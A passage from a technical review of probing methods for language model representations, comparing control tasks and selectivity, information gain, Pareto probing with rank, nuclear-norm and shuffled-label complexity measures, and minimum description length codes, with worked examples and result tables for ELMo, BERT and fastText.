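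The reversal comes almost entirely from the control task. From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6 points on random tags (from 71.2 to 65.2). Layer 1 is closer to the input, so words may be easier to identify there, which may explain the probe's slightly better tagging. Or layer 1 may make both the words and their parts of speech easier to read. Selectivity can't distinguish between these explanations, and Stanford NLP concedes in its post that the result "merely reopens the question".

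An MLP tags parts of speech almost equally well from layer 2 of ELMo and from the untrained network, but it gets only about 88 percent of the random tags right from layer 2, against 95.5 percent from the untrained network. Words are harder to identify in layer 2, so the probe probably makes up the difference with something that ELMo learned. The accuracies on real tags alone would have suggested that layer 2 had learned nothing about parts of speech. The evidence that it did is not conclusive, because a probe that can memorize 88 percent of random tags could still do much of its real tagging from word identity.

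### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs controlled baselines but object to using control tasks as those baselines. One of their objections is that a control task gives even an ambiguous word like "love" the same label every time, so the task does not resemble natural language.

That is deliberate, since the control is meant to isolate what a probe can do from word identity alone, but it is also a limitation. A probe might also memorize that a word has one tag after "the" and another after "to", and a control task based on single words provides little evidence of how well it can do that.

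Pimentel and colleagues also point out that a lookup table with no trained weights solves the control task optimally. It returns a word's label if the word occurred in training and the most common label otherwise. If a share $o$ of the test words are new and the most common label covers a share $f$ of the test labels, the table's accuracy is

$$1 - o(1-f).$$

For example, if 3 percent of the words are new and the label guessed for them is correct 13 percent of the time, a lookup table scores 97.4 percent on the control task. The same table would do worse on real tags, because it can give "dog" only one of its two parts of speech. Its selectivity would therefore be negative, which seems right for a probe that only memorizes.

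Their third objection is that memorization is part of linguistic competence, since people have to memorize words, so there is no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. But a probe that memorizes poorly can still correctly label "of" as a preposition if the network has stored that fact and makes it easy to read. Selectivity discounts facts that the probe could have learned from the labelled data, and those need not be facts about the network. Pimentel and colleagues would not accept this reply, because in terms of information it makes no difference to them whether the network or the probe did the memorizing.

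They also read Hewitt and Liang's examples differently. They take the MLP's mistakes with names ending in -s as a reason to use an even better probe, since MLPs make fewer tagging errors overall. They say the same about the MLP that tags no better from ELMo's second layer than from the baseline. This second argument seems to conflict with their own theorem, which implies that better probes make lossless representations harder to tell apart.

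An MLP that reaches 92.8 percent accuracy on random tags can memorize, but it may not have done so on the real task, where it could use easier cues. Subtracting the two accuracies gives a selectivity of 4.5, which therefore doesn't mean that the probed network supplied only 4.5 points of the real score. There is also no rule for how much accuracy to give up for higher selectivity. For predicting heads, the bilinear probe with dropout has 90.4 percent accuracy and a selectivity of 16.7, while the two-layer MLP with dropout has 94.7 percent accuracy and a selectivity of 1.3. Hewitt and Liang want both numbers to be high, but they accept that someone looking for nonlinear features might choose the MLP.

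### Whether selectivity and information gain are the same criterion

Pimentel and colleagues' own baseline was information gain, which compares a probe on the representations with one on context-free word vectors. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the dispute is smaller than it looks. They side with Hewitt and Liang on one point. Rearranged, the earlier formula for a probe's cross-entropy is

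$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}_T,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_T$ is the probe's average KL divergence. A low cross-entropy can thus come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, and these are different things.

They then measure selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Let $C$ be the control label and $\mathrm{KL}_C$ the control probe's divergence. Applying the same formula to both tasks and subtracting gives

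$$H_q(C \mid R) - H_q(T \mid R) = I(T;R) - I(C;R) + \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T + H(C) - H(T).$$

The two entropies are constants. Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the representation, which makes $I(C;R)$ zero. This leaves the mutual information plus a constant and an error of $\mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T$. The estimate of information gain has an error of the same form, one probe's divergence minus another's, so Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two criteria are equivalent when the controls are properly random.

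The independence assumption is false for Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The labels are random, but each word keeps its label, and the representation identifies the word. That is why a linear probe gets 71.2 percent of them right. If every embedding is unique, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, the representation determines the control label completely. Then $I(C;R) = H(C)$, and the difference becomes

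$$\mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T - H(T \mid R).$$

This is no longer an estimate of mutual information. If the labels were independent of the representation, no probe could do better than predicting their overall frequencies. The control would then detect overfitting but not the memorization of words that Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure.

The mistake matters less when a researcher is only choosing between probes on one representation, because $I(C;R)$ is the same for every probe and cancels in the comparison. The criteria can still disagree, because their control divergences are different quantities. In a control task, $\mathrm{KL}_C$ measures how far the probe is from a perfect lookup table of random labels, whereas the corresponding term in information gain measures how far a probe on word vectors is from the real frequencies of each word's tags. Zhu and Rudzicz equate the two by assuming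 that the control vectors carry no information about the tags, but the fastText vectors that Pimentel and colleagues used carry most of that information.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the criteria empirically, using more than 10,000 probe configurations on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish. They ranked the configurations by selectivity and by information gain, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. It was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. The correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion were also very low, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. Zhu and Rudzicz describe the agreement between selectivity and information gain as high because it is similar to these baselines. A more natural conclusion is that all these rankings are nearly unrelated, and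 that switching from accuracy to cross-entropy changes the choice of probe about as much as switching criteria.

Smaller probes usually did better on both criteria, as did probes trained with a small penalty on large weights. But probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better on both than probes without a hidden layer. Hewitt and Liang had found linear probes to be the most selective on ELMo, so the advantage of a hidden layer may not carry over to other networks.

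### Controls for other shortcuts

Researchers still use control tasks in 2026, often in modified form. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for 12 properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia language models. They define decodability as selectivity. Selectivity stayed negative in both models for two of the properties, the distance from a word to its syntactic head and the number of steps from a word to the root of the sentence.

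Negative selectivity does not show that the models lack these properties. The same words occur in the training and test sentences, so a probe can memorize their control labels. The real labels change with the sentence. For example, "dog" can be one step from the root in one sentence and five in another. The real task is therefore probably harder than the control task, and a probe could do better than chance on it and still have negative selectivity. Wang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by looking at when selectivity rises fastest during training instead of at its level.

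Other probes in the same study predict statistics such as the probability of a word given the previous word. A control based on single words wouldn't detect a probe that memorizes pairs, so Wang and colleagues assign each pair or triple of words its own random value. This partly addresses the concern that probes can memorize context, but the test set contains only pairs and triples that are absent from the training set, so memorizing them can't help the control probe. Wang and colleagues score these probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. Some selectivities exceed 1, which is possible only if the control probe's $R^2$ is negative. Such values aren't comparable with the selectivities of the part-of-speech probes, where memorization does help the control.

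A simpler precaution is to measure how well a classifier can predict the labels from an obvious surface feature alone. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the next verb in a sentence will be singular or plural, and it reached about 93 percent accuracy. Always guessing the more common answer gives 66.9 percent, and a classifier that sees only the last word before the verb gets 84.7 percent, so the last word alone accounts for about two thirds of the probe's improvement over guessing. The last word is informative because every sentence had between one and four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. If the last word is a plural noun, the subject is likely to be singular. This kind of baseline is easier to interpret than a control task because it shows how well a particular shortcut predicts the real labels, but it can only rule out shortcuts that someone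 has thought of.

Position is another possible shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied two language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They took the hidden state at each token of this reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. For each of 25 tasks, they trained a separate linear probe to predict this label from the state alone and tested it only on questions it had not seen.

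They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a probe scores a random recovering state above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance. The averages were 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But states early in the reasoning are recovering more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by working out how far along it is. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this:

- The "origin" control gives every position a fixed random label, with the overall success rate unchanged. Position plays the role that word identity played for Hewitt and Liang.
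- The "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate but the label no longer depends on the question.

For LLaMA, control probes had an average AUROC of about 0.62 on the origin control and 0.55 on the within-position control, giving selectivities of 0.22 and 0.28. For Qwen, the selectivities were 0.20 and 0.26. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, but it was only 0.04 for the Qwen probe on questions about causation, which was itself barely better than chance.

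The within-position control keeps the real relation between position and success, so it estimates how much the position shortcut helps on the actual task, whereas the random labels in the original control tasks only show what a probe could learn from a shortcut. It does not rule out other shortcuts. Some questions are easier than others, and a probe may recognise signs of an easy question, which would let it separate recovering from failed states even at the same position. Neither control accounts for token identity, so states at particular kinds of token, such as numbers, could be easier to classify.

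Researchers also use control tasks to check the directions that a probe finds. A linear probe's weights define a few directions in activation space. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the language model's training loss responds to changes along these directions, compared with random ones, and then subtracted the same measure for a control probe. When they cut the training data of their part-of-speech probes to as little as 1/64 of the full amount, the peak of the raw measure rose to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its full-data value. After they subtracted the control, the peak stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its full-data value. The control therefore removed most of an error that came from the probe's training rather than the language model.

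Some directions don't come from a trained probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas average a question's recovering states, subtract half the average of its failed states, and rotate the model's last state before a direct answer to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy on direct answers rose from 46 to 85 percent for LLaMA and from 52 to 86 percent for Qwen. Because this method has no probe that could memorize labels, they used a different control. They rotated the state towards the average of the failed states, which come from the same reasoning and the same layer. Accuracy fell to 9 and 16 percent respectively, so the improvement doesn't come from adding just any activations from the reasoning.

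This control cannot correct for how the researchers selected the states. A state counts as recovering only if inserting it produces the correct answer, so each question's direction is built with knowledge of its answer. The average of such states would probably lead to that answer fairly often. A stricter control would collect states that lead to one particular wrong answer and check whether their average produces it just as reliably. If it did, the directions would carry whichever answer the researchers had selected for. Averaging the directions over all questions in a task left accuracy at 46 percent for LLaMA and 50 percent for Qwen, about the same as without rotation, which fits that explanation.

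## Ease of extraction measured by the complexity of the probe

On the simplest definition, a property is easy to extract if a simple probe can predict it. Alain and Bengio reasoned this way when they chose linear probes, and Barez and colleagues still advise researchers to prefer simple probes where possible. But dividing probes into linear and nonlinear gives only two levels of simplicity, and it favours representations that happen to encode information linearly. Saphra and Lopez objected in 2019 that most networks' training objectives do not encourage linear encoding.

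In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measured probe complexity on finer scales and compared representations by the accuracy that probes can reach at each level of complexity. They argued that neither accuracy nor simplicity alone reveals anything about a representation. Three of them (Pimentel, Williams and Cotterell) had earlier worked on the information-theoretic paper that recommended always using the most accurate probe.

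### Rank and nuclear norm

A linear probe multiplies the representation by a weight matrix $W$ to get a score for each label. Every matrix has a list of singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which measure how strongly it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. A singular value of zero means that the probe ignores that direction. Two measures of complexity follow from this list:

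$$\mathrm{rank}(W) = \text{number of } \sigma_i > 0, \qquad \|W\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i.$$

The *rank* is the number of directions the probe uses. Building $W$ as the product of two smaller matrices limits the rank to $r$, because the probe first compresses the representation to $r$ numbers and then scores the labels from those. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, for example, compressed each ELMo vector to ten numbers.

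The *nuclear norm* $\|W\|_*$ also takes into account how large the singular values are. Because it varies smoothly enough for ordinary training methods, one can add it to the loss as a penalty:

$$-\sum_n \log p(t_n \mid h_n) + \lambda \|W\|_*$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a probe with a smaller norm and usually a worse fit. The nuclear norm is the closest convex substitute for the rank, but the two can disagree about which of two probes is simpler. Take two probes that score three labels from two activations:

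$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Probe $A$ ignores the second activation. Its singular values are $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ and 0, so it has rank 1 and nuclear norm 5. Probe $B$ uses both activations with small weights. Its singular values are 1 and 1, so it has rank 2 and nuclear norm 2. $A$ is simpler by rank, but $B$ is simpler by nuclear norm.

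The nuclear norm also depends on the scale of the representation. If every activation is multiplied by ten, a probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, which gives it a tenth of the nuclear norm but the same rank. Comparing two representations by nuclear norm therefore partly reflects the lengths of their vectors, and *Pareto Probing* describes no step that puts them on a common scale.

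Rank is a coarse measure of complexity because it can't exceed the number of labels. A probe for 16 parts of speech has at most 16 levels of complexity. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which presents the probing toolkit Probe-Ably, prefers the nuclear norm for this reason. For MLP probes, the toolkit counts parameters instead.

Rank is useful for finding out how much of a representation a property takes up. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, trained a matrix to transform word vectors so that the squared distance between two words matched the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree. When they varied the number of dimensions in the transformed space, the reconstructed trees stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, although the original vectors had 768 or 1,024. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry*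 (2021) extended the method to other properties by looking for the smallest subspace that encodes each one. Relations between words needed more dimensions than categories such as part of speech, and properties tended to take up fewer dimensions in the early layers of ELMo and BERT than in later ones.

Pimentel and colleagues criticise the rank experiment on syntax trees for leaving out simple baselines such as one-hot vectors.

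### Accuracy on shuffled labels

Rank and nuclear norm, as defined here, apply only to linear probes. To compare MLPs, Pimentel and colleagues measure how well a probe can memorize. They shuffle the training labels, train the probe on them, and record its accuracy on the same shuffled data. A probe that fits 90 percent of the shuffled labels counts as more complex than one that fits 40 percent. The idea comes from a 2017 study by Zhang and colleagues, who used shuffled labels to show how much image networks can memorize.

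This resembles Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word one random label for all its occurrences and tests the probe on new sentences. Here, every occurrence gets its own random label, and the probe isn't tested on new data. "The" may be labeled a verb in one sentence and an adverb in the next, so a probe can't fit the labels by learning one label per word.

The measure doesn't use a formula for the weights, so it works for any architecture and needs no change to the training procedure. But it can assign the same architecture different complexities on different representations. FastText gives every "the" the same vector, so a probe has to give the same answer each time and will get many of the shuffled labels wrong, however large it is. BERT gives each occurrence its own vector, so a large enough MLP could learn all the labels. A large probe may therefore count as more complex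 on BERT than on fastText, which would put BERT at a disadvantage.

A variant of the measure shuffles the words as well as the labels, so that the probe can't use regularities in the text to memorize the labels. Shuffling the words as well barely changed the results for parts of speech and syntactic relations, but probes memorized much less for parsing English sentences.

### The Pareto frontier and its hypervolume

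A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both more accurate and simpler. The Pareto-optimal probes form the *Pareto frontier*, which shows the highest accuracy available at each level of complexity. To compare two representations, one can train many probes on each and see which frontier is higher. One representation may have the higher frontier for simple probes and the other for complex ones.

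The *Pareto hypervolume* summarises a frontier in a single number. With only two quantities, it is the area under the frontier. Let $a(c)$ be the best accuracy of any probe with complexity at most $c$, and let $C$ be the highest complexity considered. Dividing by $C$ keeps the result between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{PH} = \frac{1}{C}\int_0^C a(c)\,dc$$

Suppose that four probes on representation X have the following results:

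| Complexity | Accuracy | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | yes |
| 100 | 0.85 | yes |
| 200 | 0.80 | no, the probe at 100 is simpler and more accurate |
| 300 | 0.90 | yes |

If $C$ is 400, the area is $0.60 \times 60 + 0.85 \times 200 + 0.90 \times 100 = 296$, and the hypervolume is 296/400, or 0.74. If representation Y allows a maximum accuracy of 0.80, reached at a complexity of 20, its hypervolume is $0.80 \times 380/400$, or 0.76, which is higher than X's. If $C$ is 1,000 instead, X has the higher hypervolume, 0.84 against 0.78 for Y.

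The hypervolume needs an upper limit on complexity, because without one the area would be infinite. Rank and shuffled-label accuracy have natural maximums, but the nuclear norm does not, so researchers have to choose one. A low limit favors representations that do well with simple probes, while a very high limit makes the hypervolume almost the same as the best accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues set the limit at 400 for parts of speech and syntactic relations. Their plots without a limit extend to norms of about 2,000 for English parts of speech and about 5,000 for English relations, so the limit excludes most of that range. They recommend always showing the frontier together with the hypervolume.

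### Results for parts of speech and syntactic relations

Pimentel and colleagues again probed for parts of speech and syntactic relations, using Universal Dependencies treebanks in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. They tested multilingual BERT, fastText, one-hot vectors and random vectors. For English, they also tested ALBERT and RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT. As in the earlier experiments on information gain, the one-hot vectors were trainable and the other representations were fixed.

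For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 100 linear probes, half with a nuclear-norm penalty of varying strength and half with a limit on the rank. They also trained 50 MLPs, each on both the real and the shuffled labels, with randomly chosen settings (up to five hidden layers, 32 to 1,024 units and dropout of up to 0.5).

When the nuclear norm had to be very small, one-hot vectors gave the best accuracy in every language. Pimentel and colleagues explain that a word's identity is the most important clue in these tasks, and that a very simple probe can't use much else. One-hot vectors make that identity as accessible as possible. Judging representations only by the probe's simplicity would therefore mean concluding that one-hot vectors encode more linguistic structure than BERT, a conclusion the paper calls "nonsensical".

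The next table gives the hypervolumes for parts of speech. Each cell lists BERT, fastText and one-hot vectors, in that order.

| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.70 / 0.57 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.75 / 0.70 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.71 / 0.59 |
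| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.57 / 0.45 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.69 / 0.52 |

Pimentel and colleagues report that fastText and one-hot vectors "Pareto-dominate" BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish when complexity is measured by the nuclear norm. At every level of complexity, probes can reach higher accuracy with at least one of the two than with BERT. Both are needed, since one-hot vectors alone have a smaller hypervolume than BERT in all three languages. In English, one-hot vectors were best for simple probes and ALBERT for complex ones.

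### The argument for harder tasks

Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to the tasks. A dictionary that returns each word's most common part of speech in the training data was correct for 83 to 87 percent of test words in four of the languages and 72 percent in Marathi. A similar dictionary for syntactic relations was correct for between 58 and 68 percent. The MLP experiments also support this explanation, because probes with little capacity to memorize were about as accurate as far more complex ones. A task that needs so little context can reveal little about how well a network handles context.

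They therefore turned to dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the head of every word in a sentence. Their probe is a simplified version of a parser by Dozat and Manning. It passes each word's vector through two MLPs, one for the word's role as a head and one for its role as a dependent, and then scores every possible pair. They removed the recurrent network that the original parser uses to combine information from different words, so the probe gets most of its information about context from the representation. Accuracy is the share of words for which the probe finds the correct head. To measure complexity, they shuffled the heads within each sentence.

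The table shows the hypervolumes for parsing. For comparison, the last column gives BERT's lead over fastText when the probe only had to label relations, with complexity measured the same way.

| Language | Random | One-hot | fastText | BERT | BERT's lead, parsing | BERT's lead, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
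| Finnish | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Marathi | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Turkish | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

ALBERT also reached 0.57 in English, and RoBERTa 0.54. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that contextual representations encode much more syntax than non-contextual ones, and that researchers need harder tasks to see the difference.

This fits the results in Basque, English and Finnish, where BERT's lead grew considerably. It hardly grew in Turkish, and in Marathi BERT was slightly behind fastText and almost level with random vectors. The Marathi treebank may be too small for a probe to learn parsing from any representation. The paper gives no error estimates, so a difference of 0.02 could also be noise.

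### Whether the complexity measures are at fault

The tasks can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking changes with the measure of complexity even when the task stays the same. On part-of-speech labeling in Basque and Finnish, fastText has a larger hypervolume than BERT when complexity is measured by nuclear norm, but a smaller one when it is measured by rank. In Marathi, BERT is ahead by nuclear norm and rank but well behind by shuffled labels. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which more complex probes scored higher but the ranking of the representations stayed much the same. If that were always true, the choice of measure would matter less.

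The success of one-hot vectors seems to come more from a fault in the measures than from the ease of the tasks. These vectors are trained on the labels together with the probe, so they are part of it. With 10,000 words and 300 numbers per word, for example, the vectors have three million trainable numbers, whereas the weight matrix for 16 tags has only 4,800. Rank and nuclear norm measure only the matrix. Because the nuclear norm penalty doesn't apply to the vectors, training can make them longer and the matrix smaller without changing any prediction. A rank limit is also easy to satisfy, since two dimensions are enough to put each tag in a different direction and move every word towards its usual tag.

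The random vectors test this explanation, because they identify words just as one-hot vectors do but stay fixed. By nuclear norm, their hypervolumes on parts of speech range from 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for one-hot vectors. The shuffled-label measure does include the trainable vectors, because they help the probe memorize. By that measure, one-hot vectors do no better than random vectors in English and worse in the other four languages.

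The problem also occurs in parsing, a harder task. When Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of parsing probes by nuclear norm, one-hot vectors again gave the best results for very simple probes. The choice of measure may even matter more for parsing, because MLPs were clearly better at it than linear probes. On an easy task, simple and complex probes reach similar accuracies, so how one weighs accuracy against complexity matters less.

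The boundary between the network and the probe is also unclear. Belinkov describes a probe by Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) that learns which of the network's own weights to switch off. It had a better trade-off between accuracy and complexity than an MLP probe. But most of its computation takes place in the network's remaining weights, so its apparent complexity depends on whether one counts them.

FastText may outperform BERT for a different reason than one-hot vectors do. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) compared representations by Bayesian evidence, the probability that a probe assigns to the labels when averaged over all the weights it might have had before training. This is closely related to codelength. A probe that is too simple can't fit the labels, and one that is too flexible spreads its probability over too many possible labellings,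 so both get low evidence. For each representation, they used the probe with the highest evidence among linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers.

FastText still did better than BERT on all four word-level properties tested in Turkish (part of speech, tense, number and case), while BERT did better at labelling syntactic relations in all six languages tested. Immer and colleagues think fastText benefits from building word vectors out of smaller pieces of words, since Turkish expresses much of its grammar in chains of suffixes. Finnish and Basque are also rich in suffixes, so fastText may really make parts of speech easier to extract in the languages where *Pareto Probing* found it ahead. In that case, the result would be neither a measurement error nor a sign that the task is useless.

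The same experiments count against using linear probes as the standard for ease of extraction, and Immer and colleagues call the association between the two "spurious". For word-level properties and relations, the best probe usually had a hidden layer, except on random vectors. Linear probes could also overfit. On German parts of speech, a linear probe on BERT generalized poorly unless it had a strong enough penalty on large weights.

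They present it as an advantage that their method, unlike Pareto probing, does not require choosing a complexity measure. But it does depend on which probes are allowed and on the prior, the probability assigned to each setting of the weights before training. Pimentel and colleagues had already warned that one can always choose a prior that favours some probes over others, whether or not they seem simpler. This was one of their reasons for adding the shuffled-label measure, and they call how to measure a probe's complexity "a very open problem".

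## Ease of extraction measured by description length and training data

Pareto probing keeps accuracy and complexity on separate scales, so researchers still have to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured both in bits and added them. Their score, the *codelength*, is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations, including the bits that account for the model used.

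### Sending labels with a probe

Suppose Alice has the representations of many words together with their part-of-speech tags, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If Bob considers all 45 possible tags equally likely, each one takes $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5, bits to send. If the two share a trained probe that gives the correct tag a probability of $p$, Alice can send that tag in $-\log_2 p$ bits. The length of her whole message is then the probe's cross-entropy summed over all the words, to within one bit.

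But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, because training it requires the tags. If Alice could send it without counting it toward the message length, she could use an enormous probe that had memorized every tag, and her message would shrink to almost nothing. The codelength therefore has to include the probe. Voita and Titov use two codes for this. The variational code describes the probe explicitly, while the online code lets Bob train it himself. Researchers compute these theoretical codelengths from the probe's losses, without sending any messages.

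### The variational code

The obvious method is for Alice to send the probe's weights first and then the labels. Write $h_i$ for the representations, $y_i$ for the labels, and $\theta$ for the $m$ weights of the probe. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior $\alpha$, which assigns a probability density to every setting of the weights, and on a precision $\delta$ to which Alice rounds each weight. This two-part code has the length

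$$-\log_2\big(\alpha(\theta)\,\delta^m\big) - \sum_{i=1}^n \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i).$$

Halving $\delta$ adds one bit per weight. A probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about two million weights when it takes ELMo's vectors as input, so halving $\delta$ would add about two million bits, over twenty times the entire codelength that Voita and Titov report for ELMo's first contextual layer. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the choice of precision also affects the trade-off between the two parts of the code.

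The *variational code* replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution and lets training decide how precise each weight has to be. If $\beta$ is the distribution over all the weights, the codelength is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[C(\theta)\big], \qquad C(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)}.$$

The KL divergence is the number of bits needed to encode the probe. $C(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the labels for one setting of the weights, and the code averages it over $\beta$. Suppose a single weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the weight must be around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25, encoding it takes 4.2 bits. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is precise enough, it takes 3.3 bits. A weight that doesn't affect the predictions can keep its prior distribution,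 which takes 0 bits.

Training minimizes the whole expression. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours weights near zero, which removes unneeded units from the probe during training. The size of the trained probe therefore also shows how complicated the task was.

### The online code

With the *online code*, also called the prequential code, Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights, the training procedure, and how to divide the labels into blocks, and Alice never sends weights.

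1. Alice sends the first block at the uniform rate of $\log_2 k$ bits per label, where $k$ is the number of possible labels.
2. Both train the agreed probe on that block. They use the same data and the same procedure, so they get identical probes.
3. Alice uses this probe to send the second block.
4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat the procedure until Bob has all the labels.

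Let the blocks end at the labels numbered $n_1 < n_2 < \dots < n_S = n$, and let $\theta_j$ be the probe trained on the first $n_j$ labels. The codelength is

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 k - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{i=n_j+1}^{n_{j+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_j}(y_i \mid h_i).$$

For example, suppose there are 16 binary labels in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. The table compares two representations, X and Y. The probe predicts well after four examples with X, while with Y it is still at chance after four but does equally well after eight.

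| Labels | Probability of the correct label, X | Bits, X | Probability of the correct label, Y | Bits, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | uniform code | 4.00 | uniform code | 4.00 |
| 5–8 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | | 5.88 | | 8.59 |

The online code is 2.7 bits longer for Y than for X because the probe needed more examples with Y. Testing only the last probe would show no difference between them.

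The online code has no separate term for the probe, but Voita and Titov estimate the probe's share of the total code length by subtracting the cross-entropy of a probe trained on all the data. If that probe gave each of the 16 labels a probability of 0.95, the cross-entropy would total 1.2 bits, leaving 4.7 bits for the probe with X and 7.4 bits with Y. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the same kind of difference as the area between the learning curve and the final loss, so by this measure a simple model is one that needs few examples.

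It isn't obvious that this difference measures the probe, since every bit in the message is used to encode labels. Yang and colleagues partly justify it. They prove that if a trained network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the difference is on average an upper bound on the description length of its weights, in a code adapted to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce. The result doesn't apply to a probe that still makes many errors on its training data.

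### Codelengths on ELMo

Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, control task and default MLP, which has two hidden layers. Each cell in the table gives the result for real tags, then for random ones. Codelengths are in kilobits (thousands of bits). Layer 0 contains ELMo's vectors for individual words, before the model adds context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
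|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the probe scores only 5.6 points lower on random tags than on real ones, but the online code for the random tags is more than five times as long. Averaged over the 950,028 training words, the code uses 0.10 bits per word for the real tags and 0.54 for the random tags. In the variational probes at layer 1, training reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random tags.

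At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags still have the longer code. Voita and Titov conclude that codelength is correct here and accuracy is not. That seems too harsh on accuracy. A layer 0 vector identifies the word but not its context, so it determines the word's control label completely and its real tag only in part. Accuracy reflects this correctly. The control code is long because Alice has to send every distinct word's random label at full cost the first time. If a corpus had 40,000 distinct words and each random label took 4 bits, that would come to 160 kilobits with any representation whatsoever. Part of the gap between the two codes is therefore built into the control task. (The gap at layer 0 is also smaller than Voita and Titov state. They describe the control codes as at least twice as long, but at this layer they are 1.6 to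 1.7 times as long.)

Codelength also ranks the layers differently from selectivity. Layer 2 was more selective for most of Hewitt and Liang's probes, but layer 1 has the shorter code for real tags. A shorter code can come partly from the probe recognising words, so codelength, like selectivity, does not settle whether layer 1 makes the tags themselves easier to extract.

### Untrained networks and other probe settings

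To see what training contributed, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. They compared the two networks on seven tasks from a suite in which the probe sees only the vectors of the words in question. The next table gives accuracies at layer 1 and online codelengths in kilobits. (The part-of-speech task uses a different corpus from the one above.)

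| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Code, word vectors | Code, trained | Code, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Types of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Syntactic relations | 94.0 | 90.3 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
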